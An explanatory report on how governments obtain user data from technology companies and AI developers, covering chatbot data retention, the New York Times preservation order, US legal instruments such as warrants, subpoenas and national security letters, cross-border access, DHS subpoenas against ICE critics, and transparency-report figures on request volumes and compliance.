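# Government access to user data held by technology companies, and what the record implies for AI developers

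## What AI companies store and how they could serve state control

Governments have obtained data from communications and technology companies for about a century. They have demanded the records of single customers, copied traffic in bulk, issued secret directives, bought data on the open market and signed contracts for computing. Telegraph and telephone companies received the early demands, internet companies received later ones, and frontier AI developers now receive them too. These developers build the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All of these companies are providers, meaning that they carry, store or process other people's communications or data. A provider's usefulness to a state depends on what it has stored and what the state can make it do.

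### What a chatbot provider holds on one user

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects on a person with an ordinary ChatGPT account. This includes the person's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. OpenAI also collects the prompts they type, the files, images, audio and video they upload, and data from any outside services they connect. On each visit, it records the time, browser, device and IP address, which identifies an internet connection. OpenAI works out a rough location from the IP address, and some features let the user share an exact one. ChatGPT can also carry details from one chat into the next as "saved memories".

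Some of the stored data is about people who never signed up. If a user connects a phone's address book, OpenAI uploads it and checks which of the contacts use its services. A user who pastes in a friend's messages to ask for advice also puts the friend's words on OpenAI's servers.

A telephone company knows less than a chatbot provider about what its customers think, but more about where they go. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court compared wireless carriers' location records with those of Google's Location History, an optional service. Carriers log a phone whenever it connects to a cell site. For one suspect in an earlier case, they logged 101 entries a day, each placing him within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Location History logged a phone about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. A chatbot provider has no comparably complete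 record of a person's movements unless the person shares them.

A chatbot provider holds more of a person's words than a search engine does, since people give a chatbot paragraphs of background but type only a phrase into a search engine. An email provider also holds full text, but people write email for somebody else to read. The Stanford legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a chatbot becomes more useful as it remembers more, and that the company's log of the user's life becomes more comprehensive too.

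### How long the companies keep it

How long a company keeps user data depends on the kind of account. OpenAI gives its retention periods for consumers in its privacy policy and those for businesses in its developer documentation on the API, the connection through which a customer's own software calls a model. Anthropic gives the periods for its chatbot Claude in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. ConductAtlas has summarised the current terms for Google's chatbot Gemini, and Google (2025) described an earlier version.

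| Data | Company | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat, after the user deletes it | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Consumer chat, after the user deletes it | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| Consumer chat the user leaves in place | ConductAtlas, on Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 |
| Chat with activity history switched off | Google, March 2025 | Up to 72 hours |
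| Chat that human reviewers have read | Google, March 2025 | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Chat the user allows for training | Anthropic | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed |
| Chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Anthropic | 2 years for the text, 7 for the safety scores |
| Business API traffic | OpenAI | 30 days by default |
| Business API traffic | Anthropic | 30 days by default |

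The exceptions matter more than the 30-day figure. For five years after erasing a conversation, Anthropic can keep a score that marks the conversation as a violation. Both companies also reserve the right to keep any chat longer where the law requires it.

Some business customers have zero data retention. Under this arrangement, OpenAI does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The one exception is images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires the company to report them.

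Zero retention has become harder to get for the strongest models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies on its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements. It explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt sent in the hope that one works. Banks and other regulated customers objected. Anthropic has since offered some of them zero retention again as a stopgap, and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from particular customers, with written notice.

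### The court order that stopped deletion

Outsiders can also change how long companies keep user data. The clearest case so far is the lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025), citing an OpenAI filing, reports that the judge was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might be the most likely to delete their chats.

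OpenAI complied immediately but did not tell its users until June 5, more than three weeks later (VentureBeat, 2025). Meanwhile, people kept pressing "delete" and opening temporary chats, believing the text would disappear.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans, and it did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with European data protection law. Dataconomy reported that District Judge Stein rejected the objections and pointed out that OpenAI's own terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons.

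OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve data ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the parties. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion but required it to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to several dozen website domains that the publishers had named.

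OpenAI and the Times fought separately over whether the newspaper could read any chats. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The Decoder reported that the two sides later argued over samples of 20 million and 120 million, which OpenAI estimated would take about 12 and 36 weeks to prepare. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. OpenAI appealed, although it had earlier proposed that number itself. After the district judge ruled, OpenAI handed over the logs with names and other identifying details removed or masked. In arguing for production, the Times cited Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different case.

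The episode bears on state access, even though no government asked for the chats to be preserved, because a single magistrate judge in a civil suit was able to suspend deletion for most users of the world's best-known chatbot. OpenAI said that it would use the preserved chats only to meet "legal obligations", which would include complying with a valid search warrant.

### Kinds of data and kinds of access

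Content data is what a person wrote, said, uploaded or received. Non-content data is the record around it: name, payment details, IP address, time, recipient. US law protects content more strongly, so it matters whether a prompt counts as content. Pfefferkorn argues that both prompts and replies do. For more than twenty years, courts have treated what passes between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though one party is a machine, and they have counted typed search queries as content. A federal agent applying for a warrant to OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 law on when providers may or must disclose stored data. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the government agrees, but acknowledges that the agent may just have reused a template written for email.

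Government access to user data varies in how many people it covers. In a targeted request, an agency names the person or account in advance. In a reverse search, it starts with a fact and has the company find the users who match it. In *Chatrie*, for example, police asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. Bulk collection acquires data about large numbers of people without selecting them individually. Population-level monitoring extends collection or analysis to most members of a population, without individual suspicion.

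These categories are easy to confuse. A reverse search may produce only three names, as in *Chatrie*, even though the company had to search a far larger store of records to find them. A bulk programme can collect data on millions of people and still miss most of the country. The preservation order required an enormous number of chats to be kept, but no state agency collected or analysed them, so it was neither bulk government collection nor monitoring.

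### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The main constitutional limit in the United States is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Since the 1967 wiretapping case *Katz v. United States*, courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If it did, the intrusion counts as a search, and police in a criminal investigation generally need a warrant. A neutral magistrate may issue one only if there is probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime) and the warrant specifically describes what the police may search.

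For decades the Fourth Amendment did little to protect data held by companies, because of the third-party doctrine: a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else takes the risk that the other party will pass it to the government. The Supreme Court applied that reasoning to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. It refused to extend it to a week of cell-site records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), because such records reveal so much and nobody can take part in modern life without generating them. On June 29, 2026, it held in *Chatrie*, by six votes to three, that obtaining even two hours of a person's Location History is a search. The Court likened those records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. Chatbot logs fit that description well,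 though the holding concerns only location. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises technology companies, the older cases remain good law but cover a shrinking range of records. Justice Alito, in dissent, warned that the majority's reasoning could reach search histories and purchase records, which in his view still fall squarely within the doctrine. The names, payment details and IP addresses that an AI company holds look more like the bank and telephone records of the 1970s, and are probably the least protected of its user data.

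### Four ways to use a company

A state can use a company to gain power over its users, or over other people, in four ways. The most familiar is to have the company hand over records it already holds.

The state can also have a company search its users' data. AI developers already have much of the technology to do this. OpenAI monitors content on its services for misuse, and Anthropic's new system for businesses, as Anthropic describes it, scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. A government that wanted a list of users who had asked about a protest would need the same sort of scan with a different target. Pfefferkorn similarly infers from the warrant to OpenAI that a company that can find the one account behind a known prompt can presumably find every account that entered it. A demand for all those accounts would conflict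 with OpenAI's stated policy, which requires legal demands to identify the account unambiguously.

Third, a company can supply computing or analysis without handing over any user data. The state brings its own data, such as camera footage or intercepted calls, and rents servers to store it or a language model to analyze it.

Finally, the state may control the company's service, deciding what a chatbot will answer, what it logs and who may use it. The state then has little need to make formal requests for data.

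The same three questions apply to every case: how many people it covered, whether the company was legally compelled to help or did so voluntarily or for money, and whether it knew what the state was doing with its data or machines. The preservation order covered most of ChatGPT's users. A court compelled OpenAI to comply, and the company knew fully what the order involved, but users did not know about it for three weeks.

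What ended the practice also matters, because some changes are easier to reverse than others. In July 2025, almost a year before the Supreme Court ruled, Google lost the ability to answer location warrants like the one in *Chatrie* when it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. Google could move the data back, but under the ruling the police would then be conducting a search each time they asked for it.

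## How authorities obtain one person's records

A targeted request starts with an account that investigators already know about. Suppose a detective has a fraud suspect's email address and learns that the suspect uses ChatGPT. The suspect could delete the chats, so the detective first sends the company a preservation letter. Under the Stored Communications Act, the company must then preserve the records it holds on the account for 90 days, and a second letter adds another 90. The detective does not need a judge's approval for this, but the letter does not entitle the detective to read any of the records.

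To see the data, the detective has to serve a legal instrument on the company. Which instrument depends on the kind of data and how much evidence the detective already has. OpenAI takes all government requests through one online portal and asks for the agent's name, the account, the categories of data and the period they cover (OpenAI, 2026). The company's lawyers then review the demand and can ask the agency to narrow it or a judge to quash (cancel) it. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) explains that if a company refuses an administrative subpoena, the agency must either drop it or convince a judge that it is lawful. If a demand passes review, OpenAI discloses only the data specified in the demand.

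The SCA does not require the government to tell users when it gets their content with a warrant, or when it gets their non-content data by any route, so users depend on the company for notice. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, except in emergencies and a few other cases, or where the law forbids it. A judge can forbid notice with a gag order if it would probably endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardize the investigation. OpenAI says it tells the user once such an order expires.

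### What each instrument requires and yields

| Instrument | Who approves it | Standard | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | An official at the agency | Relevance to a matter that a particular statute lets the agency investigate | Basic subscriber data: name, address, IP addresses, session times, length of service, means of payment |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor | A reasonable possibility that the data is relevant to the grand jury's investigation | Basic subscriber data |
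| Section 2703(d) order | A judge | Specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Basic subscriber data and other non-content data, such as whom the user wrote to |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Content data and all non-content data |
| National security letter (NSL) | A senior FBI official | Relevance to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying | Name, address, length of service and telephone billing records |
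| Emergency request | The company | Good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious physical injury without prompt disclosure | Whatever data bears on the emergency, including content |

An investigator needs very little to obtain a subpoena. A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether to charge someone with a crime, but prosecutors normally issue the subpoenas in its name, and no judge reviews one unless somebody challenges it. The third-party doctrine is part of the reason investigators can get names and IP addresses so easily with a subpoena.

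A national security letter (NSL) yields even less data than a subpoena but comes with more secrecy. The FBI can itself bar the company from disclosing the letter, by certifying that disclosure could harm national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company can then insist that a court review this gag order.

Emergency requests differ from the others because the law allows the company to disclose data but does not require it to. OpenAI asks the officer to explain why there is no time to get legal process and how the data would avert the danger. The company has to judge the answer quickly, often with only the officer's account to go on.

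### Why content normally needs a warrant

The text of the SCA does not always require a warrant for content. Congress wrote it in 1986, when people downloaded their email and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. The statute requires a warrant for messages in storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, it lets the government use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order if the government notifies the user, and the government can delay that notice. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) says that, on some readings, the weaker rule also covers messages the user has already opened. Pell and Salgado are both former federal prosecutors, and Salgado later ran Google's law enforcement team.

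A fraud case, *United States v. Warshak* (2010), changed the practice. In 2005, investigators used a subpoena and a section 2703(d) order to get about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider, and he did not learn of it until the following year. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that getting the emails without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that people can reasonably expect privacy in email even though their provider could read it, just as they do in letters that a post office could open and calls that a telephone company could listen to. The court held the SCA unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to take emails without a warrant.

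Warshak himself gained little from this. The court still allowed the emails as evidence because the investigators had relied in good faith on a statute that no court had yet struck down.

The ruling binds courts in only four states, but large providers operate nationally and began asking for warrants everywhere. According to Pfefferkorn, technology companies have since required a warrant for content as standard practice. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the government needs a warrant for the content of email, though its location rulings in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* support requiring one.

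The 180-day rule is still in the statute. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace it with a single warrant requirement for all content, and to let defendants exclude evidence that the government obtained by breaking certain SCA rules. Currently, a defendant generally has to show a constitutional violation to exclude such evidence.

### Whether the SCA covers chatbots

The SCA applies to two kinds of service, which Congress defined in 1986, decades before modern chatbots. An electronic communication service (ECS) lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email provider does. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, as companies that processed other firms' payrolls did in the 1980s.

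If a company provides neither an electronic communication service nor a remote computing service, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) does not restrict what it does with its users' data. According to a U.S. House report, the law's warrant and order requirements apply only to certain providers. The Fourth Amendment would probably still stop the police from seizing a person's chats without a warrant, but it restrains the government and would not prevent a company from voluntarily handing them over. The SCA does prevent the companies it covers from doing so, with exceptions such as emergencies.

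Pell and Salgado argue that chatbot prompts are covered even if the user is not communicating with anybody, because Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to include information with no second party. Legislators in 1986 knew that customers would upload data for their own use, to store it or have a computer process it, and wanted to protect that data too. A prompt that an AI service processes into text or an image is therefore the content of a communication, and the company that processes it is at least an RCS. The browser cases that Pfefferkorn cites suggest that AI companies could be ECS providers as well. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel where legal practitioners also thought many chatbots were likely to be both.

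This seems the better reading, but courts had not yet had the chance to apply these definitions to AI companies when Pfefferkorn lectured on the subject in spring 2026. The weakest point may be that the RCS rules protect content only if the provider may not access it for purposes other than storage and processing. In July 2024, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the SCA's ban on disclosure did not cover Snap and Meta, because they used their customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argued that the decision upset decades of settled understanding, and the state's supreme court agreed to review it. The same argument could easily be made against an AI developer that trains its models on users' chats.

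A product's design could also affect whether the Fourth Amendment protects its users' data. The Perkins Coie panel warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where a user relies on third-party plug-ins or several layers of AI agents, because so many companies could then see the data.

Any ruling on the definitions would affect far more than police warrants. Pervaiz (2026) shows that the same two categories also shape Section 702, which governs foreign intelligence, and the CLOUD Act, which governs data held abroad.

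### What the AI developers promise

Of three leading developers, OpenAI makes the clearest commitment. Under its policy, US law enforcement needs "a valid warrant or equivalent" to obtain content, but only a subpoena or court order to obtain non-content data. Anthropic requires "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, but doesn't specify which it requires for chats. xAI's policy, as quoted by Pfefferkorn, is similarly loose and asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

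The difference may be small in practice, because the law probably requires a warrant for content regardless of a company's policy. A written rule still helps when an agent brings a subpoena and asks for everything. Users can also learn from it what to expect, though the company can change it at any time.

Anthropic says it may reject requests that are too broad or vague, and it promises to notify users unless the law forbids it, there is an emergency or a child is at risk. If an agency wants data on a business customer rather than a consumer, Anthropic will generally ask the agency to go to that business first. An employee who uses Claude through work may therefore have to rely on the employer to resist the request.

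At least two of these companies have received federal warrants for users' chats. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI's warrant came to light in October 2025 and that Forbes called it the first known case.

The FBI obtained a warrant for records from Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes the case from an FBI affidavit. Agents were investigating a man accused of harassing a couple he knew, including by making false emergency calls that sent police to their home. The warrant produced the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The FBI also says the man used Grok to write a complaint about the husband that was sent to the husband's employer.

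This was an ordinary targeted request. The FBI already knew who the suspect was, and the prompts were direct evidence of what he had allegedly done. Pfefferkorn sees the request as another sign that federal agencies think they need a warrant for chats. The warrant is under seal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on the SCA.

### Data stored in another country

A company's servers may be in a different country from its users, its headquarters or the police. Police traditionally obtain records from another country through a mutual legal assistance treaty. For example, a British detective who wants emails from a US company asks the British government to request them from the US government, which gets a warrant from a US judge and sends back the emails. This process gives users the legal protections of the country where the company operates, but it often takes months.

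US investigators tried to avoid this process in December 2013, when they served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that a US warrant has no force in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018.

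Congress settled the matter before the Court ruled by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. The Court dismissed the Microsoft case as moot the next month. Moving data to Europe therefore does not keep it from US investigators if a company within US jurisdiction still controls it.

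The same act lets the US government sign agreements under which foreign police can seek data directly from US companies. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022, and a second, with Australia, in 2024. A British order under the agreement must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. It cannot target US citizens or residents, or anyone in the United States. It does not have to meet the US standard of probable cause, so a company's user in London can have less protection against a British order than the company's customers have against an American one.

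Most OpenAI users have a contract with its US company, but those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have one with OpenAI Ireland. Under OpenAI's policy, a foreign agency normally has to use a treaty or, for the US company, a CLOUD Act agreement, although both companies reserve the right to answer some foreign demands directly. Irish authorities need a judge's order. A US agency that wants a French user's chats might serve the US company anyway and argue that it controls the Irish company's data. OpenAI would then have to weigh the CLOUD Act against European data protection law, which restricts transfers based solely on a foreign court's order.

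The EU's e-Evidence Regulation began to apply on August 18, 2026. It lets a judge in one member state order a provider's office or legal representative in another to produce content. The deadline is normally 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency. Apart from some listed exceptions, orders for content and for most records of a user's activity require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Prosecutors can order basic subscriber data themselves, for any crime. If a case reaches beyond the country that issued the order, the authorities in the provider's country receive a copy of demands for content and can block them on certain grounds, such as press freedom. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

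It is unclear whether these rules cover chatbots. They cover communications services, but they cover other services that store or process users' data only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. ChatGPT plausibly meets that test because it saves chat histories and memories, but a company could argue that it sells answers and that storage is incidental. If the regulation applies, OpenAI Ireland can no longer require a German judge to go through a treaty, as its January 2026 policy normally does.

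### Subpoenas against critics of immigration enforcement

The law protects a person's name less than anything else a provider holds, and anonymous critics of the government have the most to lose when their names are disclosed. In 2025 and 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used administrative subpoenas to identify people who criticized or documented the work of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency.

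In October 2025, a retired man in Philadelphia read a newspaper article about the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) attempt to deport an Afghan asylum seeker and emailed the department's lead attorney, urging "common sense and decency". ACLU's *Doe v. DHS* (2026), a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, reports that DHS subpoenaed Google for information about him and his account four hours after the email. Some weeks later, two DHS agents and a police officer came to his home to question him about his message. Google told him about the subpoena, and on February 2, 2026, he asked a court to quash it. DHS withdrew it within days. His lawyers wrote in ACLU's *Notice of Dismissal* (2026) that he had received no assurance that DHS would not make other demands or investigate him again.

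DHS relied on an immigration statute in that case. In several others, it used a customs law meant for checking goods that enter or leave the country. The ACLU of the District of Columbia, which helped a Canadian critic sue, says DHS cited that law in a February 2026 summons to Google for his name, movements and browsing records. It says he had not entered the United States since 2015. In 2017, Twitter went to court to challenge a similar summons about an account that criticized the first Trump administration's immigration policies. DHS withdrew the summons a day later, and its inspector general later criticized the tactic.

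*Instagram ICE critic wins fight to stay anonymous as DHS backs down* reports that the department has offered a justification in at least one case, telling a court that community watch accounts in Pennsylvania endangered ICE agents by posting their faces, license plates and weapons. Some of the posts at issue elsewhere included an address linked to an ICE officer, but the retired man's email contained no such details.

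The companies did not behave consistently. In the Pennsylvania case, Meta privately told ICE that the agency lacked the legal authority to demand the records, according to documents that EFF obtained. Meta then told the users that it would comply anyway unless they went to court within 10 days. They did, with the ACLU's help, and DHS withdrew the demands in January 2026. EFF says Google broke a longstanding promise to its users in May 2025 when it gave ICE a student's data without giving the student a chance to object. The student, Amandla Thomas-Johnson, had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. Almost a year later, Google objected within days to a demand about ten YouTube accounts that had reported on a protest at a Minnesota church.

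By August 2026, EFF had listed 15 entries of this kind, some of which covered several accounts or subpoenas:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| DHS withdrew the demand | 10 |
| The company disclosed data | 3 (Google, PayPal/Venmo, T-Mobile) |
| The user or company objected, with no withdrawal listed | 2 |

T-Mobile disclosed records about a journalist on the date of the summons. The withdrawal rate is high partly because of how EFF found the cases. Most such demands become public only when a company notifies the user and the user finds a lawyer. Government officials confirmed to the New York Times that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of the demands, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* (2026).

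Nobody outside the government knows how many people DHS has identified in this way. It has issued more than 185,000 administrative subpoenas for all purposes since January 2025, according to a Wired figure cited in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026). Most are probably unrelated to critics. Reddit is the only company EFF found that reports DHS demands separately. It received 21 in the second half of 2025 and objected to three, which concerned 11 users who had criticized ICE. DHS withdrew all three, and Reddit described most of the others as routine. Press reports put the number of demands aimed at critics across all companies in the hundreds. That is far from population-level monitoring, but the demands can also frighten many more people than DHS identifies through them.

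EFF's list contains no demand for chatbot records. An AI developer that received one would be in much the same position as Google, because the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all allow the companies to disclose a user's name in response to a subpoena. The user's best protection would be early notice and a lawyer.

Court challenges have worked for individual users, but DHS withdrew its demands before judges could rule on whether immigration and customs laws allow them. The Justice Department then began to use grand jury subpoenas, which are harder to fight. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) describes this change in the case of one Reddit user. DHS withdrew its summons in late March 2026, two weeks after the user challenged it. On March 31, a federal prosecutor in Washington issued a grand jury subpoena to Reddit for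 records that were to go to an ICE office.

A company that ignores a grand jury subpoena risks fines, and its staff risk jail. To quash one, a person must show that it is unreasonable or oppressive. A former prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that she had seen one person try in 37 years, and the judge ruled against them. The Reddit user's challenge had reached a federal appeals court by October (Trujillo, 2026, *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users*).

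Companies can still successfully resist demands for user data. Whittaker reports that Reddit pushed back on four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related posts in the first half of 2026, and that prosecutors withdrew them or did not pursue the data.

On November 16, 2026, four users of Bluesky, X and Meta's services filed a class action against the government's whole effort to identify anonymous ICE critics, which they say prosecutors call "Investigation 18". Their first filings cite 35 subpoenas, and ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) suggests that the total is much higher. One plaintiff had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting. The government may argue that this post justified an inquiry, while the ACLU regards it as protected speech. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts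 to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that the government has until December 14 to respond and that the judge will hear arguments on January 6.

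## How many requests companies receive and how often they comply

Most demands for user data are never heard in open court, so outsiders learn how many there are mainly from companies' transparency reports. Google published the first such report in 2010, according to *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026). Ross works for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Many companies now publish figures every six months, but few laws require it and governments rarely publish their own, so each company largely decides what to count.

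### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI received 37 government requests for user data in the first half of 2024. Two years later, the half-yearly total on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page was 794. Four of the five half-years in that period look like this:

| Half-year | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total | Requests where OpenAI disclosed data | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
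| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 | 24 (65%) | 60 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 | 54 (76%) | 132 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 | 209 (68%) | 392 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 | Not on the page | Not on the page |

The total grew more than twentyfold in two years, though from a very low base. ChatGPT gained many users over that time, and investigators probably also learned that chat logs exist and can be useful. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

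In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge has usually already reviewed a demand for content. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests, and it does not explain why.

Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the 392 accounts whose data OpenAI disclosed amount to about one for every two million users. The true number of accounts would be lower if OpenAI counted some twice, for example when police first subpoenaed a suspect's name and later got a warrant for the same suspect's chats.

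Anthropic reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. Its figures for the second half are still small:

| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Requests | Accounts | Requests where Anthropic provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

Anthropic does not explain what happened to the other 13 non-content requests. It may have rejected some and referred the agencies behind others to a business customer. With so few requests, a handful of cases would change the rate a lot. These were still the newest figures on government requests on Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page when the company updated it on July 23, 2026, although the page already reported that Anthropic had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

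Ross names only OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier AI developers that have begun to report government demands. xAI is not among them, although the FBI has sought Grok prompts with a warrant. Google and Meta have reported these demands for years, but their totals do not separate requests about Gemini or Meta AI from requests about email accounts and Facebook profiles.

### How older technology companies compare

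Governments ask the older companies for data far more often. Meta received 374,516 requests in the first half of 2025, 16.3% more than in the previous six months, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). India made the most, followed by the United States. Meta postponed the figures for late 2025 by half a year, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Google's *Global requests for user information* lists 236,520 requests for the first half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, Apple received 32,240 requests about accounts. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists 27,412 requests about consumers for the same period.

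Meta is the easiest of these companies to compare with OpenAI because it publishes one count of people across all its apps. Meta (2026) reported 3.60 billion daily users in June 2026, 3% more than a year earlier, which implies about 3.5 billion in mid-2025. For the other three companies, dividing the requests each received by the world's population of roughly 8.2 billion gives a minimum rate of requests per user, since none can have more users than that. The share of requests to Meta that yielded data comes from Voronoi, a data graphics site.

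| Company | Period | Requests | Share where the company disclosed some data | Requests per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January–June 2025 | 374,516 | 79% | About 107 |
| Google | January–June 2024 | 236,520 | 82% | More than 28 |
| Apple, accounts | July–December 2025 | 32,240 | 84% | More than 3 |
| Microsoft, consumers | July–December 2025 | 27,412 | 66% | More than 3 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 309 | 68% | About 0.4 |

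OpenAI's rate is far below even the minimums. It received 794 requests in early 2026, slightly less than one per million users if ChatGPT had no more users than in October 2025. The comparison is rough because Meta counts daily users, OpenAI counts weekly users, and companies count requests differently. Google's *EU DSA Report* warns that the totals Google publishes voluntarily may not be comparable with those it publishes under EU law. But Meta's rate is more than 250 times OpenAI's, and differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

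Chatbot companies may not keep receiving fewer requests than email and social media companies. Google received 12,539 requests in the second half of 2009 and about 19 times as many in the first half of 2024. People use email and social media to contact victims and accomplices, so those accounts are probably relevant to more crimes than chatbot accounts are. That could change as people connect chatbots to their email and let the chatbots act for them.

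### What a compliance rate measures

A company counts as having disclosed data even if it handed over much less than the agency wanted. Google's 82% is the share of requests for which it disclosed "some information". That share was as low as 60% in late 2016, and the figures do not show whether Google has since become more willing to comply or agencies have written better requests.

A low compliance rate does not prove that a company resisted requests. Microsoft rejected 21% of the requests about consumers, found no data for 13%, disclosed content for 5%, and disclosed only non-content data for the remaining 61%. Apple challenged or rejected 4,258 account requests, about 13%, but this includes requests it objected to in part and otherwise complied with. If an agency then sends an amended demand, Apple counts it as a new request.

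Apple's country figures show how much the legal route a request takes matters. Apple disclosed content in response to 10,117 account requests, of which 7,845 came from agencies in the United States, 1,942 from Brazil, 293 from mainland China and 37 from all other countries, including two from Britain. Apple reports British warrants under the CLOUD Act agreement in a separate table, and it received between 2,000 and 2,499 of those for content.

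The companies also report how often they had to keep a demand secret from the user. Gag orders accompanied 77% of the 81,064 US requests that Meta received in the first half of 2025. The share at Microsoft was 32% in the second half of that year, or 1,823 orders, of which federal authorities obtained 1,473. If a user is never notified, the published total may be the only public trace of the demand.

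### National security demands

The totals for OpenAI and Google leave out US national security demands, which companies have to report separately. These are national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main US law on intelligence surveillance. Before 2014, companies could not publish anything about these demands, according to Microsoft. Microsoft and others sued, and the government agreed to let them publish numbers in wide bands. Congress wrote the bands into law in 2015.

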